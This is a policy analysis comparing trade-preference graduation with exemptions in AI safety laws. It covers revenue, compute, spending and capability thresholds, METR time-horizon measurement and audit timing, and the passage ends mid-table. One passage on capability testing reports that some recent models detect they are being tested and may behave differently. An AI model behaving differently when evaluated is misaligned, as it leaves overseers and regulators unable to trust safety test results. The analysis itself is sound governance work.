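No federal statute had overridden the state laws by late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes three attempts by the administration to curb them. In December 2025 an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House set out a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

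The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the President nor the Commission has the power to override state law. An executive order can tell government lawyers to sue, but a state law normally stays in force until a court or Congress displaces it. Pressure can still lead a state to change its law. Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026 after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued the state over it, but before any court had ruled.

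Two members of the House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted bills that might override the state laws. The draft they released in June 2026 would have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the block could have covered the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The draft's own duties on frontier developers would also have expired after three years. This sunset would have ended a burden on developers, whereas a sunset in a trade preference ends a benefit to exporters. If Congress had then renewed only the block, developers of every size would have been exempt from both the federal duties and the state laws.

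The same two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bar would cover laws that states have already passed. In November, Trahan called for a version that would let stronger state laws stand. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in the next House, which the Democrats will control.

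The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large developer quite differently from the states. The bill requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, both over the previous 36 months. A higher tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A laboratory that earned $60 million and spent $1.5 billion in that period would be large under the bill but not in California. The reverse is true of a company with $600 million in revenue and $200 million in AI spending every year. A laboratory with no revenue would be exempt from the heavier duties under both the bill and California's law.

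The bill contains some parts of a graduation clause that the state laws lack. It would test developers on the first day of each month using three years of figures, so one strong year would have less influence. A developer that qualifies for the first time would have at least 90 days to publish its framework and hire an auditor. Officials would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, publish their reasons and give 180 days' notice of any change.

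However, the officials could only raise the thresholds, so their reviews could never narrow the exemption. The bill requires them to set the figures to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. If better algorithms let a developer build an equally dangerous model with half the compute, the officials would need to lower the threshold to meet that requirement, but they would have no power to do so.

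### What a trade clause would add

These thresholds already graduate developers automatically. Nobody has to petition for a developer's removal, as American producers did to get a product graduated, and no official has to find the developer sufficiently competitive. But the clauses are less detailed than those in trade law, such as the American limit on a single product.

| | US limit on one product | California and New York | EU rule on systemic risk |
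|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Imports in one calendar year | Training compute, then group revenue in one calendar year | Training compute, or designation by the Commission |
| Notice | Ten months after the year ends | None after the year ends | None after the model qualifies |
| Way back | President may restore the preference | Automatic if revenue falls, none for compute | Reassessment of a designated model |
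| Exception above the line | Waiver | None for companies | Provider may show that the model poses no systemic risk |
| Officials can act below the line | Yes | No | Yes |
| How the line moves | Up by $5 million a year | New legislation | Delegated act |

The missing notice is a small fault. Larkmoor becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, probably before its accountants have finalised the revenue figure that makes it one. But it can track its own sales during 2027, whereas a bag maker may lose its preference because of other firms' exports. The 90 days in the FRONTIER Act would be enough to fix the missing notice. Using one year's revenue also does less harm than using one year's trade, because a company whose revenue falls below the threshold regains its exemption without having to ask.

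The lack of waivers is an advantage. In trade, many of the exporters that received waivers were those that needed them least. Under the state laws, no company over both thresholds can ask an official for an exemption. A large developer that wants lighter duties has to persuade a legislature to change a threshold for everyone, as opponents of SB 53 did in 2025. That takes more effort than a petition, but it relieves every company between the old threshold and the new one.

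The state laws also phase in their duties more gradually than trade law withdraws a preference. A developer that passes the compute threshold must first report incidents and publish basic facts, and needs a framework only once its revenue also passes $500 million. This resembles how Europe treats countries that leave the least-developed category and move down to the standard arrangement. The first step would be more effective if the states could penalise a developer that ignored it.

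The most serious gap is below the thresholds. If a company in California builds a dangerous model with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or builds a frontier model but has little revenue, no official can end its exemption. The Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

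## Should an AI exemption end with competitiveness or with capability?

A tariff preference is a form of help, so a government can reasonably end it when the exporter no longer needs help. An AI safety exemption also saves its holder money, but it leaves other people exposed to a risk that the waived safety requirements might have reduced. Many of those people will never use the developer's models or benefit from its growth. A developer can therefore still need its exemption after its models have become too dangerous to exempt.

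### Who pays when the benefit ends at the wrong time

| | Ends too early | Ends too late |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff preference | The exporter and its workers lose sales, and importers pay more | Rival exporters and domestic producers lose sales, and the treasury collects less duty |
| AI safety exemption | The developer pays for compliance, and customers may lose a competitor | The public bears a risk that the duties might have reduced |

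In trade, ending a preference too early seems to do more harm than ending it too late, at least for small exporters, whose sales to the US fell steeply after they lost their preferences. A preference that lasts too long is expensive but easy to correct. If Tavara, the invented bag exporter, keeps its preference for one unnecessary year, the US Treasury loses about $33 million and can start collecting the duty the next year.

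Ending an AI exemption too late is probably a worse mistake than ending it too early. A developer that loses its exemption a year too soon pays for an extra year of compliance. One that keeps it a year too long will most likely do no harm, but it has a small chance of causing a disaster that later compliance cannot undo. If the developer has published its model's weights, for example, nobody can recall the copies.

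A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let c be the yearly cost of compliance, L the damage a disaster would do, and d the amount by which the duties lower the yearly chance of one. The exemption costs society more than it saves if

d × L > c.

If compliance costs $1 million and the damage is $1 billion, the level above which California's law treats property damage as catastrophic, the two sides are equal when d is one in a thousand.

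That leaves out the value of competition. Suppose customers would gain V a year from having the developer in the market, and q is the chance that compliance costs keep it out. The condition becomes

d × L > c + q × V.

If V is $200 million and q is 5%, the duties have to lower the yearly chance of disaster by at least 1.1 percentage points to be worth imposing. If q is 0.5%, a reduction of 0.2 points is enough. Much of the disagreement over small developers is about d and q, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of either.

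*More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written while the California bill was still before the Legislature, argues that d is small: the bill's requirements would do little to reduce risk and would cost more than they are worth for companies of any size. This is an argument against imposing the duties on any developer, so it doesn't support exempting only small ones. The post may also undervalue the information that the duties produce, because one developer's incident report can warn all the others.

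### Ability to pay and ability to do harm

Calling an AI developer "competitive" could mean that it has enough money to comply, or that its models rival the best and may therefore be able to do serious harm. Trade officials can ignore this distinction, because exporting a lot of bags does not make a country dangerous. AI legislators need to assess a developer's finances and its models' capabilities separately.

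Bommasani and colleagues describe two uses for thresholds. Some spare companies a burden, such as the American wage law that exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue from certain record-keeping. Others direct regulators' attention to the companies that need it most, such as the $250 billion in assets above which an American bank counts as systemically important. What a threshold measures should depend on its purpose. Revenue or headcount suits a law meant to encourage start-ups, test results suit one meant to prevent misuse of dangerous capabilities, and the number of users suits one concerned with large-scale disruption. By that standard, California's revenue threshold suits the aim of helping new companies but not that of preventing catastrophes.

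Asking both questions gives four combinations.

| | Its models could do serious harm | Its models could not |
|---|---|---|
| Can afford the duties | Apply them in full | They would cost the company little and achieve little |
| Cannot afford the duties | Apply them, and reduce or share the cost | Exempt the developer |

The difficult case is a poor developer with a dangerous model. Exempting the developer fully, as if it were a struggling exporter, would ignore the people its model puts at risk. A government could instead make compliance cheaper, for example by providing a standard safety framework or testing the model at public expense. The WTO's agreement on customs procedures similarly links a poor country's obligations to outside help in meeting them.

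Such developers may be rare at present. Belfield's (2024) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that developers with more resources, including computing power, are probably better able to undergo scrutiny, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of what they spend on development. If a training run costs $100 million, a $1 million compliance programme adds 1%.

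They could become common as training gets cheaper. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the efficiency of AI algorithms has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $12.5 million to match in four years and about $1.6 million in eight, even if the price of computing never fell. The same compliance programme would then add more than 60% to the cost of training an equally capable model.

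Competitiveness is relative, while danger mostly isn't. An exporter becomes less competitive when its rivals improve. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon stays just as useful for that purpose after better models appear, although defences may improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best. That is a sensible way to decide where auditors should look first, but a developer could drop out of the category while its model remained dangerous.

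### Developers whose size and capability diverge

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is well funded but has no sales. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the laboratory with two colleagues in June 2024. It has raised about $8 billion and has roughly 50 employees, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) notes that SSI had released no model, product or paper by mid-November 2026. SSI expects an investment from the chipmaker Nvidia to multiply its computing power by ten within a year, as Dina reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

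SSI could afford a compliance programme, since a cost of $1 million a year is about 0.0125 per cent of what it has raised. But SSI has no revenue, so it could count as a large frontier developer in California only if a company with enough revenue controlled it. Nvidia has enough revenue, but its investment, which FutureSearch puts at $5 billion, would buy less than a sixth of SSI at the last published valuation of $32 billion, which is probably too little for control.

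The exemption also helps SSI keep its work secret. It spares smaller developers from reporting on models they use only internally, so SSI could train a model beyond the compute threshold, use it for years in its own research and tell the state nothing about it unless a serious incident occurred. FutureSearch finds the company hard to forecast, but expects it to build a frontier-class model around April 2031 without having shown the public anything.

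Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, is a less clear case. It raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in 2025, before it had released a model, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It now sells a cloud service that lets customers adapt AI models, and it launched a second model of its own in November 2026, according to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*.

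Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July with open weights. SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026) reports that it has 975 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion at a time. The usual rule of thumb counts only the parameters in use, so each trillion tokens of training text takes about 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Inkling would have needed about 400 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold through ordinary training. It is probably far below the threshold and so outside the state's law.

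That may be the right result, depending on what Inkling can do. Axios suggests that Murati may decide case by case, publishing a model's weights only when the risks seem manageable. A developer not covered by the law makes that judgement alone.

The best open-weight models now come from Chinese laboratories, which trail the leading American companies by some months. Bommasani and colleagues listed models from Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek among the most capable of March 2025. Alibaba and Tencent are among the world's largest technology companies, while DeepSeek is the report's example of a small organisation that can build an influential and potentially risky model. A revenue test would treat the three differently for reasons unrelated to what their models can do.

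A compute test can also miss a leading model from a large company. Alibaba's model on that list, QwQ-32B, has 32 billion parameters, so it would have needed more than 500 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. California's law would almost certainly not have covered it, despite Alibaba's revenue and the model's place among the best of its time.

IBM, by contrast, had about $63 billion in revenue in 2024, the year it released Granite 3.0, a family of business language models whose largest member had eight billion parameters. A test based on revenue alone would have given IBM heavier duties than SSI. About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million that year, according to figures cited in *More on SB 53*. California's compute test excludes nearly all of them, since most will license a model instead of training one.

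### What should bring a developer under the duties?

Supporters of a size-based exemption want to keep compliance costs from shutting out new companies and leaving the public dependent on a few firms. A customer who distrusts one developer is also safer if they can switch to another.

But a frontier model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it", as *More on SB 53* puts it. It adds that thresholds of this kind can discourage growth, citing France's rules for firms with 50 employees, and that large buyers may outsource the regulated work to exempt firms. The exemption is also less necessary than it looks. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that a compute threshold already spares smaller developers, because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Adding a revenue exemption mainly helps companies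 that can afford such a run.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes choosing which companies to regulate by how much they spend. Its illustrative rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The rule would probably cover SSI once the company starts paying for ten times as much computing power.

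Supporters of a test based on a company's spending argue that many risks come from how the company operates rather than from any single model. A foreign government might steal an algorithmic secret, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A developer might also have one model that can act on its own but has little dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Together, the two could be more dangerous than either alone. Spending also changes more slowly than technology, so legislators would not have to rewrite the test as often.

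Companies could try to evade the rule by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies are close to the frontier that such a scheme would be noticed. A spending test would cover SSI, but it could miss a future company like DeepSeek that builds a dangerous model from behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this problem. If such models spread widely, controls on who may use or possess them might threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

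Others would judge the model instead of the company. Belfield accepts that a capability test would be more direct than a compute test, but he objects that governments often learn what a model can do only after training, when someone could already have stolen it. Before training starts, a developer already knows roughly how much compute it will use. The Center for Data Innovation prefers a definition based on dangerous capabilities, and would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop that definition and keep it current.

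Ball and Ramakrishnan object to both compute thresholds and capability tests. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and a compute threshold would almost certainly have missed it. A capability test would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring new duties. This second objection is serious if developers can choose whether to test, but weaker if everyone above a fairly low compute threshold has to run the same tests, although a reluctant developer could still run them badly. Bommasani and colleagues similarly think compute works best as an easy first filter, followed by closer scrutiny.

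There is a good case for allowing no exemption for the gravest risks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges small businesses lower yearly fees for licences to handle radioactive material but holds them to the same radiation limits as everyone else. A small AI developer whose model could help someone kill thousands of people has no better claim to lighter safety rules. Such a model is hard to identify without putting every university and hobbyist through expensive tests, which is another reason to begin with a filter.

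A model's capability should determine whether a duty applies, and the developer's ability to pay should determine how much help the developer gets in meeting it. A spending test is also useful because it covers risks that come from how a large company operates, but low spending should not exempt a developer whose model is dangerous.

### Could an exempt developer pass the tests for an infant industry?

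Economists have long debated when a government should protect a young industry from foreign competition. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill accepted a temporary tariff for a new industry that suited the country and could be expected to survive later without protection. The Irish economist Charles Bastable added that the eventual benefits have to repay the costs of protection. Because the costs come first, both sides need discounting to present values:

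sum of B<sub>t</sub> ÷ (1 + r)<sup>t</sup> > sum of C<sub>t</sub> ÷ (1 + r)<sup>t</sup>,

where B<sub>t</sub> and C<sub>t</sub> are the benefits and costs in year t, and r is the discount rate.

An industry can pass Mill's test but fail Bastable's. Suppose protection costs consumers $10 million a year for five years, after which the industry survives unaided and benefits the country by $6 million a year for ten years. The benefits total $60 million and the costs $50 million. But at a discount rate of 5%, the benefits are worth about $36 million today and the costs about $43 million, so the protection was a mistake.

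Most frontier developers would pass Mill's test, but many would pass it on the first day of an exemption because they can already afford the duties. Such a company is not an infant, whatever its revenue. Later economists pointed out that private investors can fund a promising firm through its early losses, so it needs public help only if investors cannot see its prospects or if much of the benefit will go to others. The first condition does not seem to apply to SSI, whose investors have already put in $8 billion.

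An exempt developer may also not learn what it will need to know when the exemption ends. A protected bag factory gets better at making bags with practice, but an exempt AI developer can get better at building models without practising how to assess their risks, so it could reach the end of its exemption with a much more powerful model and no safety team. Waiting would still save it some money, because other companies and auditors would have worked out standard methods by then.

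Bastable's test is harder to pass because the costs include the expected harm to the public. Suppose the duties would lower the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by half a percentage point. A four-year exemption then costs the public an expected $20 million and saves the developer $4 million. Without discounting, the extra competition would have to be worth more than $16 million for the exemption to pass. For a developer whose models could not cause such a disaster, the expected harm is close to zero, so almost any benefit is enough to pass.

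An exemption that passes this test may still be unfair, because the calculation adds up the developer's savings and the public's losses as though both fell on the same people. In ordinary infant-industry protection, consumers pay higher prices but can hope for cheaper goods later, whereas the victims of an AI disaster might get nothing in return.

### Ending the exemption one duty at a time

Legislators can grant partial exemptions, because some duties cost much less than others. Bommasani and colleagues note that incident reporting costs a company money only when there is an incident to report. Companies also already produce, for their own use, much of the information that a transparency law would make public. Legislators therefore have little reason to exempt any developer from these duties once its model has passed the first filter.

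Independent audits are more expensive, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance that depend on how advanced the developer is. They recommend the first level, which matches the best practice of early 2026, as a baseline for frontier AI generally. The second gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on the company's own claims. Brundage and colleagues want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach it soon. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

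Starting with the cheapest duties has one serious drawback. The duties that a poor company can most easily afford are not always the ones that a dangerous model most needs. If cost alone set the order, a ten-person company whose model could help someone make a pathogen might have to report an incident afterwards but not test the model beforehand. Evidence of danger should therefore be able to bring the expensive duties forward. A schedule might look like this:

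| Duty | When a small developer's exemption ends | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents and publish basic facts | When it trains a model above a low compute figure | The developer |
| Run basic screening tests | At the same point | The developer, with free public tools |
| Write and follow a safety framework | A year later, or at once if the screening finds a serious danger | The developer, with a standard template |
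| Commission outside tests and protect the model from theft | When the screening finds a serious danger | The developer up to a limit, then a public fund |
| Undergo a full yearly audit | When it is near the frontier or its model poses a grave risk | The developer up to a limit, then a public fund |

Suppose the limit is 2% of the developer's yearly spending. A company that spends $20 million a year would pay $400,000 towards outside tests that cost $900,000, and the fund would pay the remaining $500,000. The fund could also make the results more trustworthy. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on alternatives to the usual arrangement, in which auditors rely on the companies they audit for their income.

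The limit should be a share of spending, not revenue. If it were 2% of revenue, SSI would pay nothing and taxpayers would cover the whole bill for a company that has raised $8 billion from investors.

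## How measuring a developer differs from measuring exports

Every line of that schedule depends on a figure that somebody has to supply, such as a compute total, a test result or a year's spending. Trade officials rarely have trouble getting their figures, because a government that grants tariff preferences already counts its imports. When a container of Tavara's bags arrives, the importer declares the product code, value and country of origin, and customs officers can open the container to check. Government statisticians then add up the declarations. Neither Tavara's government nor its factories supply the total, so they cannot lower it by reporting less.

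The product codes are also stable, because their first six digits follow an international classification that governments revise only every five or six years. Officials can therefore usually compare one year with the next. Export values can also be added together, so two factories that each sell $50 million of bags contribute $100 million to the total. Importers make mistakes, and some lie about where goods come from, but a false declaration usually affects only one of the thousands of shipments in that total.

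Bommasani and colleagues suggest judging a measure for AI by when the figure becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Customs totals do well on all three. Of the four main AI measures, revenue comes closest to customs totals on these criteria but is the least informative about danger, while capability tests assess danger most directly and are the hardest to run well.

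| Measure | Who has the figures | When they know | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports | The customs service | Within about two months | Yes, from published statistics |
| Revenue | The developer and the tax authority | After the year ends | If the company is listed |
| Training compute | The developer and any cloud company it uses | Roughly, before training starts | In part |
| Research spending | The developer | Roughly, before the year starts | If the company is listed, and then only the total |
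| Tested capability | The developer and any testers it admits | Weeks after training ends | If the model is public |

### Revenue

Accountants follow established rules for measuring revenue, and auditors check the figures at larger companies. Companies listed on American stock exchanges generally have to publish annual figures within about three months of their financial year-end. Private companies, which include many AI start-ups, choose what to publish. Tax authorities know what a company earned, but secrecy rules generally stop them from telling other officials.

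Accounting choices can still determine which side of a threshold a developer is on. Suppose customers pay $560 million for a developer's models through a cloud company that keeps 20%. If the accounting rules treat the developer as the seller, it records revenue of $560 million. If they treat it as a supplier to the cloud company, it records $448 million. California's threshold of $500 million lies between the two.

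A bigger problem is that revenue lags behind capability. Suppose that in March 2027 a developer finishes training a model that rivals the best, using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and starts selling it in June. If its annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it becomes a large developer under SB 53 in January 2029, 22 months after it built the model.

Revenue also depends on what else a company sells, as IBM's case showed. Counting employees would not help, because Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look fairly small by that measure, as Bommasani and colleagues note.

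### Training compute

Training compute measures what a developer put into a model. Its main advantage, as Belfield argues, is that the developer can estimate it before training starts. The total is

C = n × s × u × t,

where n is the number of chips, s is the number of operations each chip can perform in a second, u is the fraction of that capacity the training actually uses, and t is the time in seconds. If 30,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, run for 100 days at 40% of capacity, the total is about 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup>. At 38% of capacity it is about 9.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The first model is over California's threshold and the second is under it.

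Regulators mostly have to take the developer's word for these figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU's AI Act, a revoked American executive order and Britain's voluntary arrangements all lacked an independent technical way to verify a reported total. The developer may also be the only one that knows whether the law applies to it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI law in New York to warn that a rule can fail when each company decides for itself whether it is covered. If a company files nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law.

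Cloud companies could provide a partial check, because their billing records already show what type of chip a customer used, how many and for how long. But each company has records only for its own customers, and a developer that trains models in its own data centre has no such bill. The records also leave utilisation (u) uncertain, although data on power use would help to estimate it.

Ownership records are incomplete too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about 78%, to the companies that owned them. Even a complete register of owners would not show what anyone had used the chips to compute.

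Manufacturers could build meters into the chips. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but its engineers designed them for debugging and did not secure them against tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. Even if chip companies had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper came out, regulators could not have relied on the meters before late 2031.

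Even an exact count of operations would be an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Bommasani and colleagues point out that models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, need very different amounts of compute. Better algorithms also change what a given amount of compute can achieve. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, as it has often done, a developer could match a January 2026 model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in May 2027 and about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in January 2029. California's law would then exempt models as capable as those legislators meant it to cover.

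Meanwhile, the richest developers keep using more compute. Ansari reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate it would grow 64-fold in three years, and a fixed threshold would cover a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier.

The laws also don't count inference, the computing a model does when it answers a question or carries out a task. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that neither the EU's compute threshold nor the revoked American order accounted for inference, and SB 53 likewise counts only the compute used to develop a model. Capability can rise without more training compute, so an accurate training total can understate what a model can do.

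### Spending on research

A developer's research spending includes the salaries and failed experiments that a model's compute total leaves out. Managers set a budget before the year starts, so a law can apply to planned spending, but the final figure comes with the annual accounts. Listed companies generally publish their research and development spending, but one that makes phones, cars and AI models may give a single figure for all three.

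Legislators would have to decide how to count the chips that a developer buys. Suppose one developer rents computing for $300 million a year and another buys $1.5 billion of equipment that will last five years. Spread over its life, the equipment also costs $300 million a year. But if the law counts money when it is paid, only the second developer passes a threshold of $1 billion a year. Measuring over a longer period would not necessarily help. Over three years the first developer would pay $900 million and the second $1.5 billion, so only the second would pass a $1 billion threshold like the FRONTIER Act's.

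Developers also use the same chips for research and for serving customers, and their own finance departments decide how to divide the cost. Valuing compute at cloud prices, as New York's first bill did, would solve the problem of valuing chips that developers own, but not the problem of dividing the cost between the two uses.

A research budget may also buy more than it used to. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggested in a November 2026 study that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If developers get twice as much progress from the same budget, they can make twice as much progress before reaching a fixed spending threshold.

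### Tested capability

METR also publishes one of the best-known measures of what AI models can do, which it calls a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which has the form

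p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>β</sup>),

where p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model itself usually works several times faster.

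Tests of this kind cannot start until the model exists. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks for each model, partly because its staff have to repair broken tasks and repeat runs. That is much quicker than waiting for a year's accounts, but someone may still steal the model before the tests finish, which is the problem Belfield raises.

Capability tests also stop working when models become too good at them. In a progress report, METR (2026) says that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. By early 2026, the best models could do so many of the tasks that the remaining ones hardly distinguished between them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had ended exemptions at 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence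 whether that model had crossed the threshold.

Longer tasks are the obvious solution, but they are expensive to time. When METR (2026) expanded its collection in January, only five of the 31 longest tasks had times measured from people who completed them, and METR estimated the rest.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could plausibly make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that large would be unacceptable in customs data. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

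The score also depends on how much work the testers put in. METR connects each model to software that gives it tools, chooses the set-up after trying the model on a small group of tasks, and corrects failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. Testers who skipped this work would probably get a lower score from the same model. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless, because more skilful testers might get a higher one. Scores can also be too high, because models sometimes pass a task without doing it, so METR's staff review suspicious runs by hand.

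Some recent models detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, so a reassuring result could reflect the test conditions more than the model's usual behaviour. Trade officials don't have this problem with exports, because weighing a shipment doesn't change its weight.

Success at software tasks also does not guarantee success elsewhere. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI tests, its researchers found none of the results useful, although newer models have since come close to an acceptable standard. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's measure with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These gaps matter more for predicting AI's effect on jobs than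 for a safety law, because a model with poor research judgement may still be very good at finding flaws in other people's software.

Outside testers also depend on the developer for much of their evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access but had the right to remove confidential information from the published version. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. An exporting country has no comparable power over American trade statistics.

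Testers can also leave models out. METR warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and at one point in 2026 it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, all from large, well-known developers. A small company's model would be even easier to miss.

### How quickly the figures go out of date

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Over m months, horizons therefore grow by a factor of

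2<sup>m ÷ 3.6</sup>.

At that rate, the horizon doubles ten times in three years, which multiplies it by 1,024. Tavara's bag sales, growing at 6% a year, would rise by 19% in the same time. The table applies the formula to several of the delays in trade and AI law. Its last column uses the slower trend that METR found for 2019 to 2025, a doubling about every seven months.

| Delay | Example | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at seven months |
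|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | EU deadline for notifying the Commission of a powerful model | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |
| Ten months | US deadline for ending a product's preference after the year of trade | 7 times | 2.7 times |
| One year | California's review of its definitions | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Two years | Longest gap between reviews under the FRONTIER Act | 100 times | 11 times |
| Three years | EU review of product sections | 1,000 times | 35 times |

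Averaging would add to the delay. If horizons grew a thousandfold in three years, a three-year average like the EU's would be only about a seventh of the latest figure.

The measure might become unusable before the next review. Kinniment and colleagues found that in November 2026 the best public models could manage tasks that take a person up to about 27 hours. A thousandfold increase would bring that to almost 28,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. No tester could wait for a person to finish such a task.

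The trend may not last that long, and it is better established for some kinds of work than for others. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which makes it much more reliable than any single horizon. Even so, a 10% change in either direction in a 3.6-month doubling time would put three years' growth between about 550 and 2,200 times. Epoch AI found that AI capability began to improve faster around 2024 on several measures, but those mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Naam reports that the horizon for OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the popular forecasts implied.

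A model with a time horizon a thousand times longer would not be a thousand times more dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that the scale is uneven. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier for an AI model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

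Still, a review every three years would be far too slow even on the older trend. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want findings to lapse when their assumptions stop being true, and new reviews after major releases and serious incidents. A trade official doesn't need such a rule, because nothing Tavara does in 2019 can change how many bags it sold in 2018.

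### Measuring distance from the frontier

Testers can avoid some of these problems by comparing models with one another. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier this way, as "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". To apply their definition, an official could find when the leading model of the time first matched the developer's current score and count the months since.

This calculation needs only a ranking of models on the same test, so the uneven scale that Fithian found matters little. An error in the human times also matters less, because the models stay in the same order even if every horizon is 2.3 times too long. Comparing a horizon with an absolute threshold of ten hours would include the full error.

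The range of models that count as frontier depends on the pace of progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year, so a model with a tenth of the leader's time horizon would just qualify. If they double every seven months, a model would need almost a third of the leader's time horizon.

A relative test also makes each developer's position depend on its rivals, as Tavara's position in Europe depended on Belmar. Officials may not know where the frontier is. If a leading developer keeps its best model for internal use, outsiders will compare other developers with an older model and underestimate how far behind they are.

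### Three developers under four tests

Three invented developers, A, B and C, show how much the choice of measure matters. A and B earn all their revenue from AI models. C is a large technology group that earns $12 billion of its $50 billion revenue from them. Customers spend a total of $100 billion a year on AI models. One of the four tests, also invented, applies to any developer with more than 10% of this market.

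| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $600 million | $80 million | $50 billion |
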